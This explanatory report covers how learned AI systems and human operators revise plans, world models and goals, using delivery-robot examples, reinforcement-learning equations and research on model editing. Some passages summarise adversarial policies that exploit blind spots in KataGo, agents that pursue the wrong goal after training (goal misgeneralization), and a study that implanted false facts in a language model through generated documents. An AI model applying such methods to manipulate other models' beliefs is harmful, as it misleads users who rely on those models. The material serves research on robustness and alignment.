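# How learned AI systems and human operators revise their models and goals during operation

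## What can change in a learned system while it works?

A learned AI system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training, on examples or by trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and some of the software that steers warehouse robots. Developers usually finish training a system before it goes into service, so its model of the world and its standard for ranking outcomes change little while it works. A human operator, such as a driver or a pilot, can abandon a plan in the middle of a task and can also abandon the understanding of the task behind it. When people and machines share work, this difference affects how well they cope with unforeseen events.

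### The parts of a learned system

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a house across a river, usually over a bridge. One morning a barrier closes the bridge. The terms for describing what happens next come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the parts of such a system, and each has a counterpart in the robot.

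The score is the *reward*, a single number that the robot receives at each step and that defines its goal. In this example, it is 10 when the parcel reaches the door and 0 at every other moment. The *policy*, written π(u | x), is the rule that gives the probability of each action u in each situation x. After training, the robot's policy gives a high probability to turning towards the bridge at the junction outside the depot. A *world model* is whatever the robot uses to predict what will happen next, in particular after its own actions. For example, it might predict that a left turn at the junction leads to the bridge. The world model is optional in the textbook, since some methods find a good policy by trial and error without one.

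The *value function* estimates how much reward lies ahead over the long run:

V^π(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes when the robot starts in situation x and follows the policy π, r₁ is the reward one move later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.9 and the door five moves away by the bridge, turning towards the bridge has a value of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. A longer road over a second bridge takes nine moves and has a value of about 3.9. Now suppose the barrier goes up three moves along the usual route. A robot that drives to the barrier, comes back and takes the longer road needs fifteen moves, so the true value of that first turn falls to about 2.1. The learned estimate stays at 5.9 until a learning procedure updates it with the new outcome.

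In most current systems, a neural network holds the policy, the value function or the world model. A network consists of connected units, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, explains that the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. The network computes the figure of 5.9 from its weights each time the junction appears in the input, so there is no separate entry for the figure that a technician could delete.

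### Four levels of change

The least that the barrier demands is a new estimate of the present situation. The robot never has the true state of the world, only camera images and other partial, noisy observations, from which it maintains an internal state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the update in two steps:

z(t+1) = U(P(z(t), a(t)), o(t+1))

The function P predicts the next internal state z from the previous state and the action a, and U then corrects the prediction using the new observation o. When the barrier comes into view, the robot's state changes, in effect, from "forty metres from an open bridge" to "in front of a barrier". The overview distinguishes this process, which runs at every step, from any update of the policy's parameters, which happens on a slower time scale. A human driver makes the equivalent correction by looking up. Both the robot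 and the driver can misjudge the situation, because the same view may fit a closed road or a barrier that workers forgot to remove.

The next deeper level of change is *replanning*, in which the robot chooses new actions but keeps the same world model and goal. It removes the blocked crossing from the search and finds the second bridge. The driver also replans, though people do not always do so automatically. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* (Spiers and Gilbert, 2015), a review of brain research, divides the response to a blocked path into detecting the change, inhibiting the current plan and selecting another course, which may first lead away from the destination. A familiar bridge in a new colour is surprising but does not require a new plan, as a broken bridge does. In one study covered by the review, licensed London taxi drivers navigating a virtual London did not always report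 replanning at the moment they discovered a change.

Suppose next that a passer-by tells the driver that the bridge lifts for ships at high tide and will come down in ten minutes. The driver now has a new world model. Waiting may beat the detour, and tomorrow the same thing will happen at a different hour. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, use the term for the picture of its surroundings that an agent carries inside it: which things are there, what rules they obey, how they change and what causes what. They distinguish the model of one particular place, such as a mental map of New York, from abstract knowledge that still applies after a move to another city. Their formula for learning from new evidence e puts the two in a chain:

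P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) …

Ω₁ is the model of this town, Ω₂ is the more general knowledge that makes some local models more likely than others, and Ω is the whole stack. A driver who already understands tides and ships needs only a single remark to form the right Ω₁. How to correct the robot's Ω₁ depends on where it is stored. An operator can add the bridge's opening hours to an ordinary map file, but there is no such entry to edit if the town is represented only in a network's weights.

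At the deepest level, the goals or values change. The driver finds an injured cyclist beside the barrier, stops, calls an ambulance and delivers the parcel late. The map was right and the detour was available, but the delivery no longer came first. A robot can accept a new goal in a limited sense. The overview describes policies of the form π(a | s, g), which take the goal g as an input alongside the situation s, so a dispatcher can type in another address. But helping the cyclist can't be entered as an address. If the training reward counted only parcels, it gave the policy no basis for ranking an injured person above a delivery, and in this framework the user defines the reward from outside the system.

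In this report, *reframing* means a change to the concepts, rules or goals used to understand a task. It includes the tide and cyclist examples but not the detour.

An observer who sees only behaviour can easily mistake a failure at one level for a failure at another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan and then forced them to take detours. For a model that had learned from shortest routes, random detours on only 1% of moves cut the score from 0.99 to 0.69, while a true street map would score 1. Vafa and colleagues concluded that such models had not recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the most accurate of these networks, which had learned from random walks and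 handled detours much better. They could read off 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and altering these internal representations changed the routes accordingly.

Yet the same network made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides under severe detours, in which the test overrode the network's choice three times in four. Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors mainly to the signal for the taxi's current position. This signal weakened when the taxi had made many moves but was still far from its goal, a condition that training had almost never included, and the network then placed the taxi at the wrong intersection. Strengthening the signal restored much of the performance. The apparent fault in this network's world model was largely a fault in its estimate of the present situation, which a better map would not have corrected.

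### Training, freezing, testing, deploying

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a typical language model's life as a sequence in which developers train the model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen version and deploy it. Later they may collect feedback and repeat the steps with a successor. A *frozen* system's weights do not change while it is in use. A coding assistant whose training ended in January therefore contains nothing about a software library released in March, and it can repeat a mistake that its user has corrected many times. One reason for developers to accept these limits is that a safety test describes the system in use only as long as the system stays the same.

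Barto's handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that adjusts its policy from accumulating experience while it interacts with its surroundings. A robot built this way could keep learning while operating in the street. Developers may freeze a policy before deployment, but reinforcement learning does not by definition require this.

Much can still change when the weights are frozen, because a network's output depends on its input as well as its weights. The barrier changes the camera image, which can change the robot's action. Some networks also carry an internal memory from one moment to the next. The overview describes recurrent policies, whose hidden state summarises past observations, so a robot using one could retain information about the barrier after turning away from it. The software around the network can store a line such as "bridge shut, 8.10" and feed it to the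 network the next morning. The plan can change whenever the software computes a new one.

Chatbots that appear to remember their users mostly work through such notes. According to the article in Transformer, the software keeps chat information in a separate database, which the model can consult like a file attachment, and a user's praise during a chat does not change the model's weights. A note affects what the model does only if the software puts it back into the *context window*, the limited amount of input that a language model can take into account at once. By early 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words). Two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to the article.

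### Three kinds of system

How much can still change after training depends on the system's design. One design is an agent trained for a single task by reinforcement learning without a world model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this model-free approach as learning the best action for every state directly from interaction. Once frozen, the robot's policy turns each situation into an action, and it has no separate plan to revise. The robot will take the detour if closed bridges occurred often enough in training to shape the policy, or if its training happens to generalise that far. Memory helps only partly. According to the overview, recurrent policies typically do not plan actions to gather information, such as driving closer to read a sign, because they do not represent uncertainty explicitly. Such behaviour can arise, however, when training rewards learning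 across many tasks.

A planner that searches with a learned world model keeps the prediction and the choice of action apart. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is a video model with a version, V-JEPA 2-AC, for controlling robot arms. Its developers first trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on a small amount of robot data, from which a predictor learned what the arm's actions lead to. *UniJEPA* (2026) sets out a similar sequence as an algorithm: train an encoder that turns images into compact lists of numbers, freeze it, train the predictor on recorded actions, and only then plan. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

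Σ ‖ẑ(h) − z(g)‖²

where z(g) is the encoded image of the goal and ẑ(h) the predicted encoding after h actions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same scheme with a much larger predictor. The planner scores many candidate sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, takes a new image and plans again.

Such a system therefore replans as it operates, and an operator can change the goal by supplying another picture. Without retraining, V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories absent from its robot training data. The tasks were short, such as reaching, grasping and moving an object, so the result is more evidence about new rooms than about new rules. Planning each action takes about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates full images, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). A delivery robot of this type would detect the barrier through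 its camera, and its search could select the second bridge. But the search can only compare futures that the predictor generates, so it won't favor waiting if the predictor never forecasts a lifted bridge coming down again.

A language-model agent keeps as text much of what the other designs keep in separate parts. The software around the model, called a *harness*, feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The context window can hold sentences describing the state of the road, the current plan, the passer-by's remark about the tide and an instruction to put injured people before parcels. When such input changes the agent's behaviour without changing its weights, the process is called *in-context learning*. It may let the agent make changes at all four levels without retraining. Only testing can show whether a sentence about the tide then governs the agent's later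 predictions as a real change of world model would, or whether contrary habits from training persist alongside it.

### Retraining and reconsidering

A learned system can change some of its weights during a task, based on what it has just observed. This is called *test-time adaptation*, and it falls between reconsidering and *retraining*, which means changing the weights in a separate process before the system returns to use. The claim to be tested, that a machine needs retraining where a person only needs to reconsider, leaves out test-time adaptation.

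The claim may be true at one level and false at another. It fails for the detour, at least for planners, which find a new route without changing any weights. It is more plausible for the lifting bridge when the world model is stored in the weights, and for the cyclist when the training reward left out such cases. Opinion is most divided on language-model agents. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* rejects the optimists' argument that an employee's first six months of experience might one day fit into the context window, so that nobody would need to update the weights. It argues that a store of context that grows with every lesson does not scale, and that people compress what they learn in a way that helps them to generalise.

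The part of the claim about people also needs testing. People have no separate retraining phase, because the brain keeps changing its connections while they work, so "only reconsidering" may include some learning that would count as a change of weights in a machine. A driver at the barrier who is able to reconsider may still not do so in time.

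## Why does a learned value function lag behind a change of goal or route?

After the barrier closed the bridge, the delivery robot's stored estimate for the turn towards the bridge stayed at 5.9, although the true value had fallen to about 2.1. The estimate lagged because a value function stores how much future reward to expect without storing the facts about routes and goals on which that estimate depends. When one of those facts changes, the estimate stays the same until further experience corrects it or another part of the system recalculates it.

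### What a stored value leaves out

Many learning agents store a value for every action a in every situation s, written Q(s, a). The *Bellman equation* gives the condition that the best possible values, marked with an asterisk, must satisfy:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

In words, the value of an action is the reward r that it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′, averaged over the possible outcomes. *Q-learning* moves the stored values towards a solution of this equation without using a world model. It makes one correction after each move:

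Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression in brackets is the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the correction closes, from a tenth when α is 0.1 to all of it when α is 1.

The new estimate is based partly on the stored value of the next situation, a method that Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from single moves instead of waiting for the end of a journey, but an outdated value later in the route can make an outdated value at the start appear correct.

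No one can recover the reasons for a value from the number alone. With a discount of 0.9, a value of 8.1 could mean a certain reward of 10 on the third move, a certain reward of 9 on the second, or an 81% chance of 10 on the first. News that the third move has become impossible matters only in the first case, but the agent has stored 8.1 in all three. Daw and colleagues describe such "cached" values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

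### A closed road

Suppose the robot is at a junction where the left road reaches the depot in 3 moves and the right road in 5. The reward for arriving is 10, and it is discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each move after the first, so twice on the left road and four times on the right. The stored values are therefore 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 for turning left and 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.561 for turning right.

The last link on the left road now closes, and the robot cannot detect this from the junction. Each trip to the left ends at the closure with a reward of 0. The robot is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest stored value. It updates its values in the order it travels, with a learning rate of 0.1.

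| Failed trips so far | Value of turning left | Value of the second move | Value of the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 8.91 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 8.03 | 8.27 | 5.90 |
| 10 | 7.53 | 6.62 | 3.49 |
| 15 | 6.61 | 4.94 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 6.39 | 4.63 | 1.85 |

The first two failed trips do not change the value of turning left at the junction. On those trips, the robot updates that value using the value of the second move, which is still 9, and 0.9 × 9 gives 8.1 again. The value of the left turn can fall only after the value of the second move has fallen. It drops below 6.561 after 16 failed trips, and the robot turns right on the seventeenth.

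A learning rate of 1 shortens this to three failed trips, one for each move on the road. If the robot updated its values from the end of the trip backwards, it would need 14 failed trips at a rate of 0.1 and one at a rate of 1. Designers usually choose smaller rates because a robot with a rate of 1 would discard a good estimate after one chance failure, such as a van blocking the road for a minute. Once the greedy robot has switched, it never tries the left turn again, so the turn keeps its value of 6.39 even if the link reopens.

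All of this assumes that learning continues. If the weights were frozen, the stored value would stay at 8.1 and the robot would turn left on every trip.

A planner stores the links and the rewards instead of their combined value. Once it deletes the closed link, its next calculation gives 0 for the left turn and 6.561 for the right, so it switches. If a dispatcher reports the closure, the planner can switch without making a failed trip. A model-free system cannot use such a report. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, it cannot change its policy in response to a changed environment until it directly experiences the long-term consequences of following that policy.

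Daw and colleagues point out that planning by searching a deep tree of possible futures takes time and memory and is prone to error, while looking up a stored value takes little computation and adds almost no error of its own. An agent that has to act quickly may do better with stored values for as long as its surroundings stay familiar.

### Between stored values and planning

Some methods store more than one number per action but less than a full model. The *successor representation* splits the value function into two parts, which *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* writes as

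V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in situation s′ and M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the agent expects when it starts from s. At the junction, the entry for the depot is 0.81 after a left turn and 0.6561 after a right turn. Multiplying by 10 gives the familiar values.

Suppose a shop two moves along the right road starts to pay 5 for a parcel dropped off on the way. If an agent with a successor representation learns of this payment, it multiplies 5 by the stored entry for the shop, 0.9. The value of turning right becomes 4.5 + 6.561, or about 11.1, so the agent changes direction immediately. The greedy Q-learner might never discover the payment, because it never turns right.

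The closed link is another matter. The entry of 0.81 for the depot came from trips on the open road, and the agent has to unlearn it by travelling. With the same learning rule and a rate of 0.1, the entry shrinks at exactly the pace of the Q-value, so this agent also needs 16 failed trips. The algebra in *Reward Bases* shows the reason:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

T holds the probabilities of passing from each situation to the next under the current policy, and I is the identity matrix, which counts the present situation. The rewards do not appear in M, so the agent can replace them without changing M. But changing a single link alters T and, through the powers of T, can alter many entries of M.

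Some changes of reward also cause errors, because T depends on the policy. For example, suppose a shop on a side street off the left road has never given any reward. The agent has had no reason to go there, so the shop's entry in M is close to 0. If the shop begins to give a reward of 30, the product of that entry and the reward stays close to 0, although a planner would find the new reward at once.

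*Goal-conditioned values*, Q(s, a, g), take the goal as an additional input, just as the policies described earlier take a typed-in address. During training, the agent learns how good each action is for many different goals. A dispatcher can then change the destination without any new learning, provided that training covered the new destination or a similar one. These values adapt no better than ordinary ones to a closed link, which may make their estimates wrong for every destination beyond it. Changing the goal input also can't capture every change of reward, since a preference such as "arrive late rather than wake the neighbours" may not correspond to any goal that the input can express.

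| What the agent stores | After a changed reward | After a changed route |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free values | Must relearn from experience | Must relearn from experience |
| A model for planning | Adapts once it has the new reward | Adapts once it has the new link |
| Successor representation | Adapts at once where the old policy went | Must relearn from experience |
| Goal-conditioned values | Adapts at once to a goal that training covered | Must relearn from experience |

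### Revaluation in rats and people

Animals show both kinds of behaviour, and experimenters can tell them apart by changing the value of a reward after training. In the typical experiment that Daw and colleagues review, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by feeding the rats before the test or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food, so that the rats can't learn anything new about the outcome during the test.

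Moderately trained rats press the lever less, as if they foresee the particular food it brings and no longer want it. After extensive training on one lever and one food, rats keep pressing at much the same rate, as an agent with cached values would. But extensively trained rats that can perform two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to a change in a food's value. Entering the magazine, the last act before the food, also seems to stay sensitive, though the evidence for this is weaker.

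Daw, Niv and Dayan explain the pattern with a model in which a tree-search system and a caching system work in parallel, and whichever has the less uncertain estimate controls the action. In their simulations, tree search is more certain early in training because each new experience immediately affects the values of all situations. For the lever press, which is further from the food, caching eventually becomes more certain because each step of search adds error. The model was meant to reproduce only the qualitative pattern in the rats, and it does. It also suggests that practice can make an animal less ready to revise, even when the animal once had the knowledge to do so.

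People fall somewhere between pure planners and purely model-free learners. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017) reports an experiment in which Momennejad, Russek and colleagues trained participants on sequences of situations that led to rewards. They then changed a later part of the sequences, let participants experience only that part, and tested their preferences at the start of the sequences. Participants adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions between situations. A pure planner should adjust to both changes and a purely model-free learner should adjust to neither, so the difference suggested that participants used a successor representation.

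A larger follow-up, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, supports and complicates this result. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people, half of them with high-risk drinking habits, in a virtual apartment or bar. Participants moved through ten situations in five stages, looking for cash in the apartment and drinks in the bar. They had 24 trials to learn which of four paths gave the most reward. In the next nine trials they started midway, with either a reward or the transitions between situations changed. In the last five trials they chose from the beginning again, without seeing where their choices led.

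The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment switched correctly after a changed reward far more often than they switched by mistake in a control condition, where the best path stayed the same. After a changed route, nine trials with the new connections did not lead them to revise the whole path, and they switched to the newly best path not significantly more often than they switched by mistake in the control condition (odds ratio 1.30, p = 0.855).

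But participants also did well when a reward appeared in a place that the best path had bypassed, as in the side-street example above. The standard successor representation fails in such cases, and the 2017 experiments had found people weaker at them. Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People may build their predictive map from early, more or less random exploration, so that it includes places off the best path. Or they may be planners who update their knowledge of routes more slowly than their knowledge of rewards. A version of the first account fitted the choices slightly better (141 against 148 on a measure where lower is better), but the data are not enough to decide between the two. Participants also answered faster after a changed route (529 milliseconds) than after a changed reward (576), which is unexpected if they were searching through possible paths and so gives some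 support to the first account. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely more on model-free values.

So people do not always see at once what a changed route implies, even though they can plan. But these participants had to discover the new connections by trial, whereas the passer-by explained the lifting bridge to the driver.

### Keeping the goal outside the model

Engineers have a standard way to avoid storing the goal in learned values. *Model predictive control* computes a short plan at every step from a model of how the system responds and a separate cost that states what the operator wants. In its basic form, the controller looks for the actions u that minimise

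c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1}), where x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

Here f is the model, c is the cost, and the horizon H is the number of moves the controller looks ahead. The robot-arm planner V-JEPA 2-AC is one such controller, and its cost is the distance to a goal image.

The model f describes only what actions do, so an operator can replace the cost c while the system is running. For example, the operator can switch from a cost that favours speed to one that favours smooth driving, and the next plan reflects the change without retraining. A closed road requires correcting f instead.

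The method's weakness is that it counts only the rewards within its planning horizon. A robot that plans two moves ahead finds no reward if the depot is three moves away. Planning further ahead takes more computation, and errors in a learned model build up with each predicted step. Designers therefore often add a learned value V(x_H) for the last situation in the plan, which estimates the reward that would come after it.

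That addition makes the plan depend on the old goal again. If the robot at the junction plans two moves ahead and then consults a stored value, it stops planning just before the closed link, which is the third move on the left road, and uses the old value of 10. Discounted twice, this gives 8.1, so the robot turns left even if its map already shows the closure. With a horizon of three moves, the search would reach the closed link and the robot would turn right. A change of goal causes the same problem. The operator can change how the planner scores moves inside the horizon, but unless the value function is goal-conditioned, it still ranks situations at the end of the horizon by the old goal until someone retrains it.

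### Blind spots in Go programs

The strongest Go programs are planners of this mixed kind. They search through possible continuations and use a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. The best-known defeat of such a program is Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game of his March 2016 match against DeepMind's AlphaGo, which he won with an unexpected 78th move, though he lost the match four games to one. A single game can't show whether a program has a lasting fault, because nobody can repeat it under controlled conditions.

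Later attacks on KataGo, a leading open-source program, provide stronger evidence because researchers could repeat them thousands of times. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opposing program trained to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This opponent draws KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring because KataGo does not detect the danger. The opponent steers play into positions that the network misjudges, without any change to the goal or rules of the game.

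Tseng, McLean and colleagues report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that this opponent won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits (a measure of the amount of search) per move. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play against ordinary opponents. With more search, the attackers won less often, but the weakness remained.

Retraining repaired the original fault. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained networks defended well against the first attacker. They did not defend well against variants of it:

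- A network from December 2023 lost 65% of games to an updated ring attack at 4,096 visits. It also lost 91%, at 512 visits, to a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
- The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. The network of May 2024 still lost 56% of games to another ring attack, even with 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough repair, training attacker and defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but it lost 81% of games at 512 visits to a newly trained attacker that had used less than 5% as much computing power. The new attacker had again found a form of the ring. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, another design for processing images, did not help. The weakness is therefore less likely to come from one network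 design, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is learning mainly from games the system plays against itself.

The variants look much alike to people. According to the same paper, amateurs easily learn to recognise the ring and can tell a novice how to defend against it. A person can apply one explanation to the whole class of positions, but the network learned each variant more or less separately. The weakness may have narrowed since 2024, but there is little sign that anyone has removed it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists it among the known imperfections of such programs, though it reports no new test.

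### When training leaves the goal ambiguous

A value function can also be wrong from the start without anyone noticing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

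This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agents were meant to get the coin, but training had rewarded getting the coin and going right equally, and they learned to go right.

In these agents, an *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic*, the learned value function, guides the actor's training by estimating values. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went through the wall and on to the right in all 114 cases. Correcting the critic's values after training would therefore not have redirected the actor, because the actor's behavior depended on its own weights.

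More varied training helps a great deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. A little variety is not always enough, though. In a related maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner during training. It kept using the corner as a guide unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

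Training that maximises average reward has a general weakness here, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best average. A mouse that always runs to the corner can then pass as successful if no more than 1% of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere. Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score in a maze and the score that the policy obtains:

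G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the maze, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary selects the mazes with the highest regret, which for this mouse are those with the cheese away from the corner, and the agent trains on them until its worst regret is small. In theory, a policy whose worst regret is close enough to the minimum can't fail badly in any permitted maze. In experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than standard training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

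The guarantee holds only if developers can generate the revealing mazes before the agent goes into service and the reward is correct in them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a different approach, in which an agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward and sought the coin there. An ordinary CoinRun agent in use has neither option. It receives only the game's pixels, so an operator who sees it run past the coin has no way to tell it what the coin is worth.

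## Why does one new fact not correct a learned world model?

An error in a system's world model can be as hard to correct as an error in its goal. If the delivery robot uses a map file, a technician can mark the bridge as closed with one change, and a world model written as program code is just as easy to correct. But in a neural network, no weight represents only the bridge, so changing any weight also affects predictions about other places.

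### Three bridges and two weights

A toy network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows the difficulty. It predicts how many minutes the robot needs to cross each of three bridges.

| Bridge | Prediction | w₁ = 5, w₂ = 5 | w₁ = 15, w₂ = 5 | w₁ = 15, w₂ = −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | w₁ | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Middle | 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| South | w₂ | 5 | 5 | −2.5 |

Roadworks now raise the crossing time of the north bridge from 5 to 15 minutes. Setting w₁ to 15 corrects that prediction but also raises the predicted time for the middle bridge from 7 to 13 minutes, although nothing has changed there. Lowering w₂ to −2.5 brings the middle bridge's time back to 7 but makes the south bridge's time negative. No pair of weights gives the correct times of 15, 7 and 5 minutes for the north, middle and south bridges. If the three times were stored as separate entries in a list, only the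 north bridge's entry would need to change.

The network stores facts in a *distributed representation*, which means that each fact depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many facts. Because of this sharing, what the network learns about one bridge can improve its predictions about similar ones. Real networks have far more weights than this one, but they also store far more facts.

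Beckmann and colleagues measured how much the patterns for different intersections overlap in the taxi network that had learned from random walks through Manhattan. The network's internal state at each step is 1,600 numbers, and its patterns for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within a 244-dimensional subspace. The angle between an intersection's pattern and the most similar other pattern averages 48°, where 90° would mean no overlap. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so confusing them often does no harm. But changing how the network represents one intersection would probably also change how it represents others with overlapping patterns.

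### Editing a single fact

*Model editing* tries to change one fact in a trained network and leave the rest alone. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the model normally, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in a middle layer recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

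Their editing method, ROME, treats one such layer as a memory W that turns a key k, standing for the subject, into a value v, standing for what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the activity inside the layer. This gives the key k\*.
2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes its predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.
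3. Change the weights so that the key produces the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the layer's usual keys overlap. The formula uses C to find the change that disturbs other stored values least, but that disturbance may still be large. In the toy network, the formula sets the north bridge to 15 minutes but also moves the middle bridge from 7 to about 10.7 and the south bridge from 5 to about 2.1.

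On a standard test with 10,000 statements, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Its successor, MEMIT, can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). A later method, AlphaEdit, is designed to confine each change to directions that stored facts do not use.

Correcting one fact in a model also requires updating the facts that depend on it and leaving the others unchanged. If the Space Needle stood in Paris, it would also stand in France and its visitors would pay in euros, but its architects would be the same people. RippleEdits, a test by Cohen and colleagues, checks such effects for 5,000 edits. Methods that change a model's weights scored below 50% on this test, according to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

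Newer work has not solved the problem. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 of the RippleEdits changes to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Edits made with an adapted version of MEMIT often failed even on the direct question when a name had several tokens. A correction to the method made the edits succeed much more often, but the results do not show whether related facts changed to match. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict an edit's knock-on effects from how entangled the model's internal representations are.

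*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, one of the methods, did poorly. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, even though the researchers had broken the story around each fact into single-sentence edits.

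Further training on 40,000 generated documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, usually instilled a false fact in a model. The documents included news articles and textbooks written as if the fact were true. The retrained models used the fact in their code and estimates, and their answers mostly stayed consistent with it when a second model generated arguments against it. The training was less effective for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

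A single sentence stating a fact also leaves many of its consequences open. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the year might change in length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues therefore wrote a description of several paragraphs for each fact before generating the documents, and found that variety among the documents was a main reason the facts spread so widely. A network can therefore learn a new fact along with many of its consequences, but in this experiment that required a large retraining set.

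### A wrong number and a missing concept

Some corrections are easy in principle because the model already has a place for them. Suppose a warehouse robot predicts its stopping distance from its speed v, the friction μ between wheels and floor, and gravity g:

d = v² / (2μg)

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the formula predicts that the robot will stop in about 0.4 metres from a speed of 2 metres per second. On a newly polished floor, it slides 2 metres. Putting that distance into the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.1, and updating this one number corrects the predictions for every other speed.

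Now suppose that part of the floor is a conveyor belt. The robot stands still on it, with v equal to 0, and drifts towards the wall. The formula predicts a distance of 0 for every value of μ, so the model needs a new quantity, the speed of the floor, to explain the drift.

In the Bayesian scheme of Ying and colleagues, more evidence may not help. If moving floors have a probability of 0 in the general knowledge Ω₂, their probability stays 0 after any observation, because each update multiplies by the earlier probability. A person who has used an escalator might start with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the drift is 10,000 times more likely on a moving floor than on a fixed one, observing it once raises that probability to about 91%.

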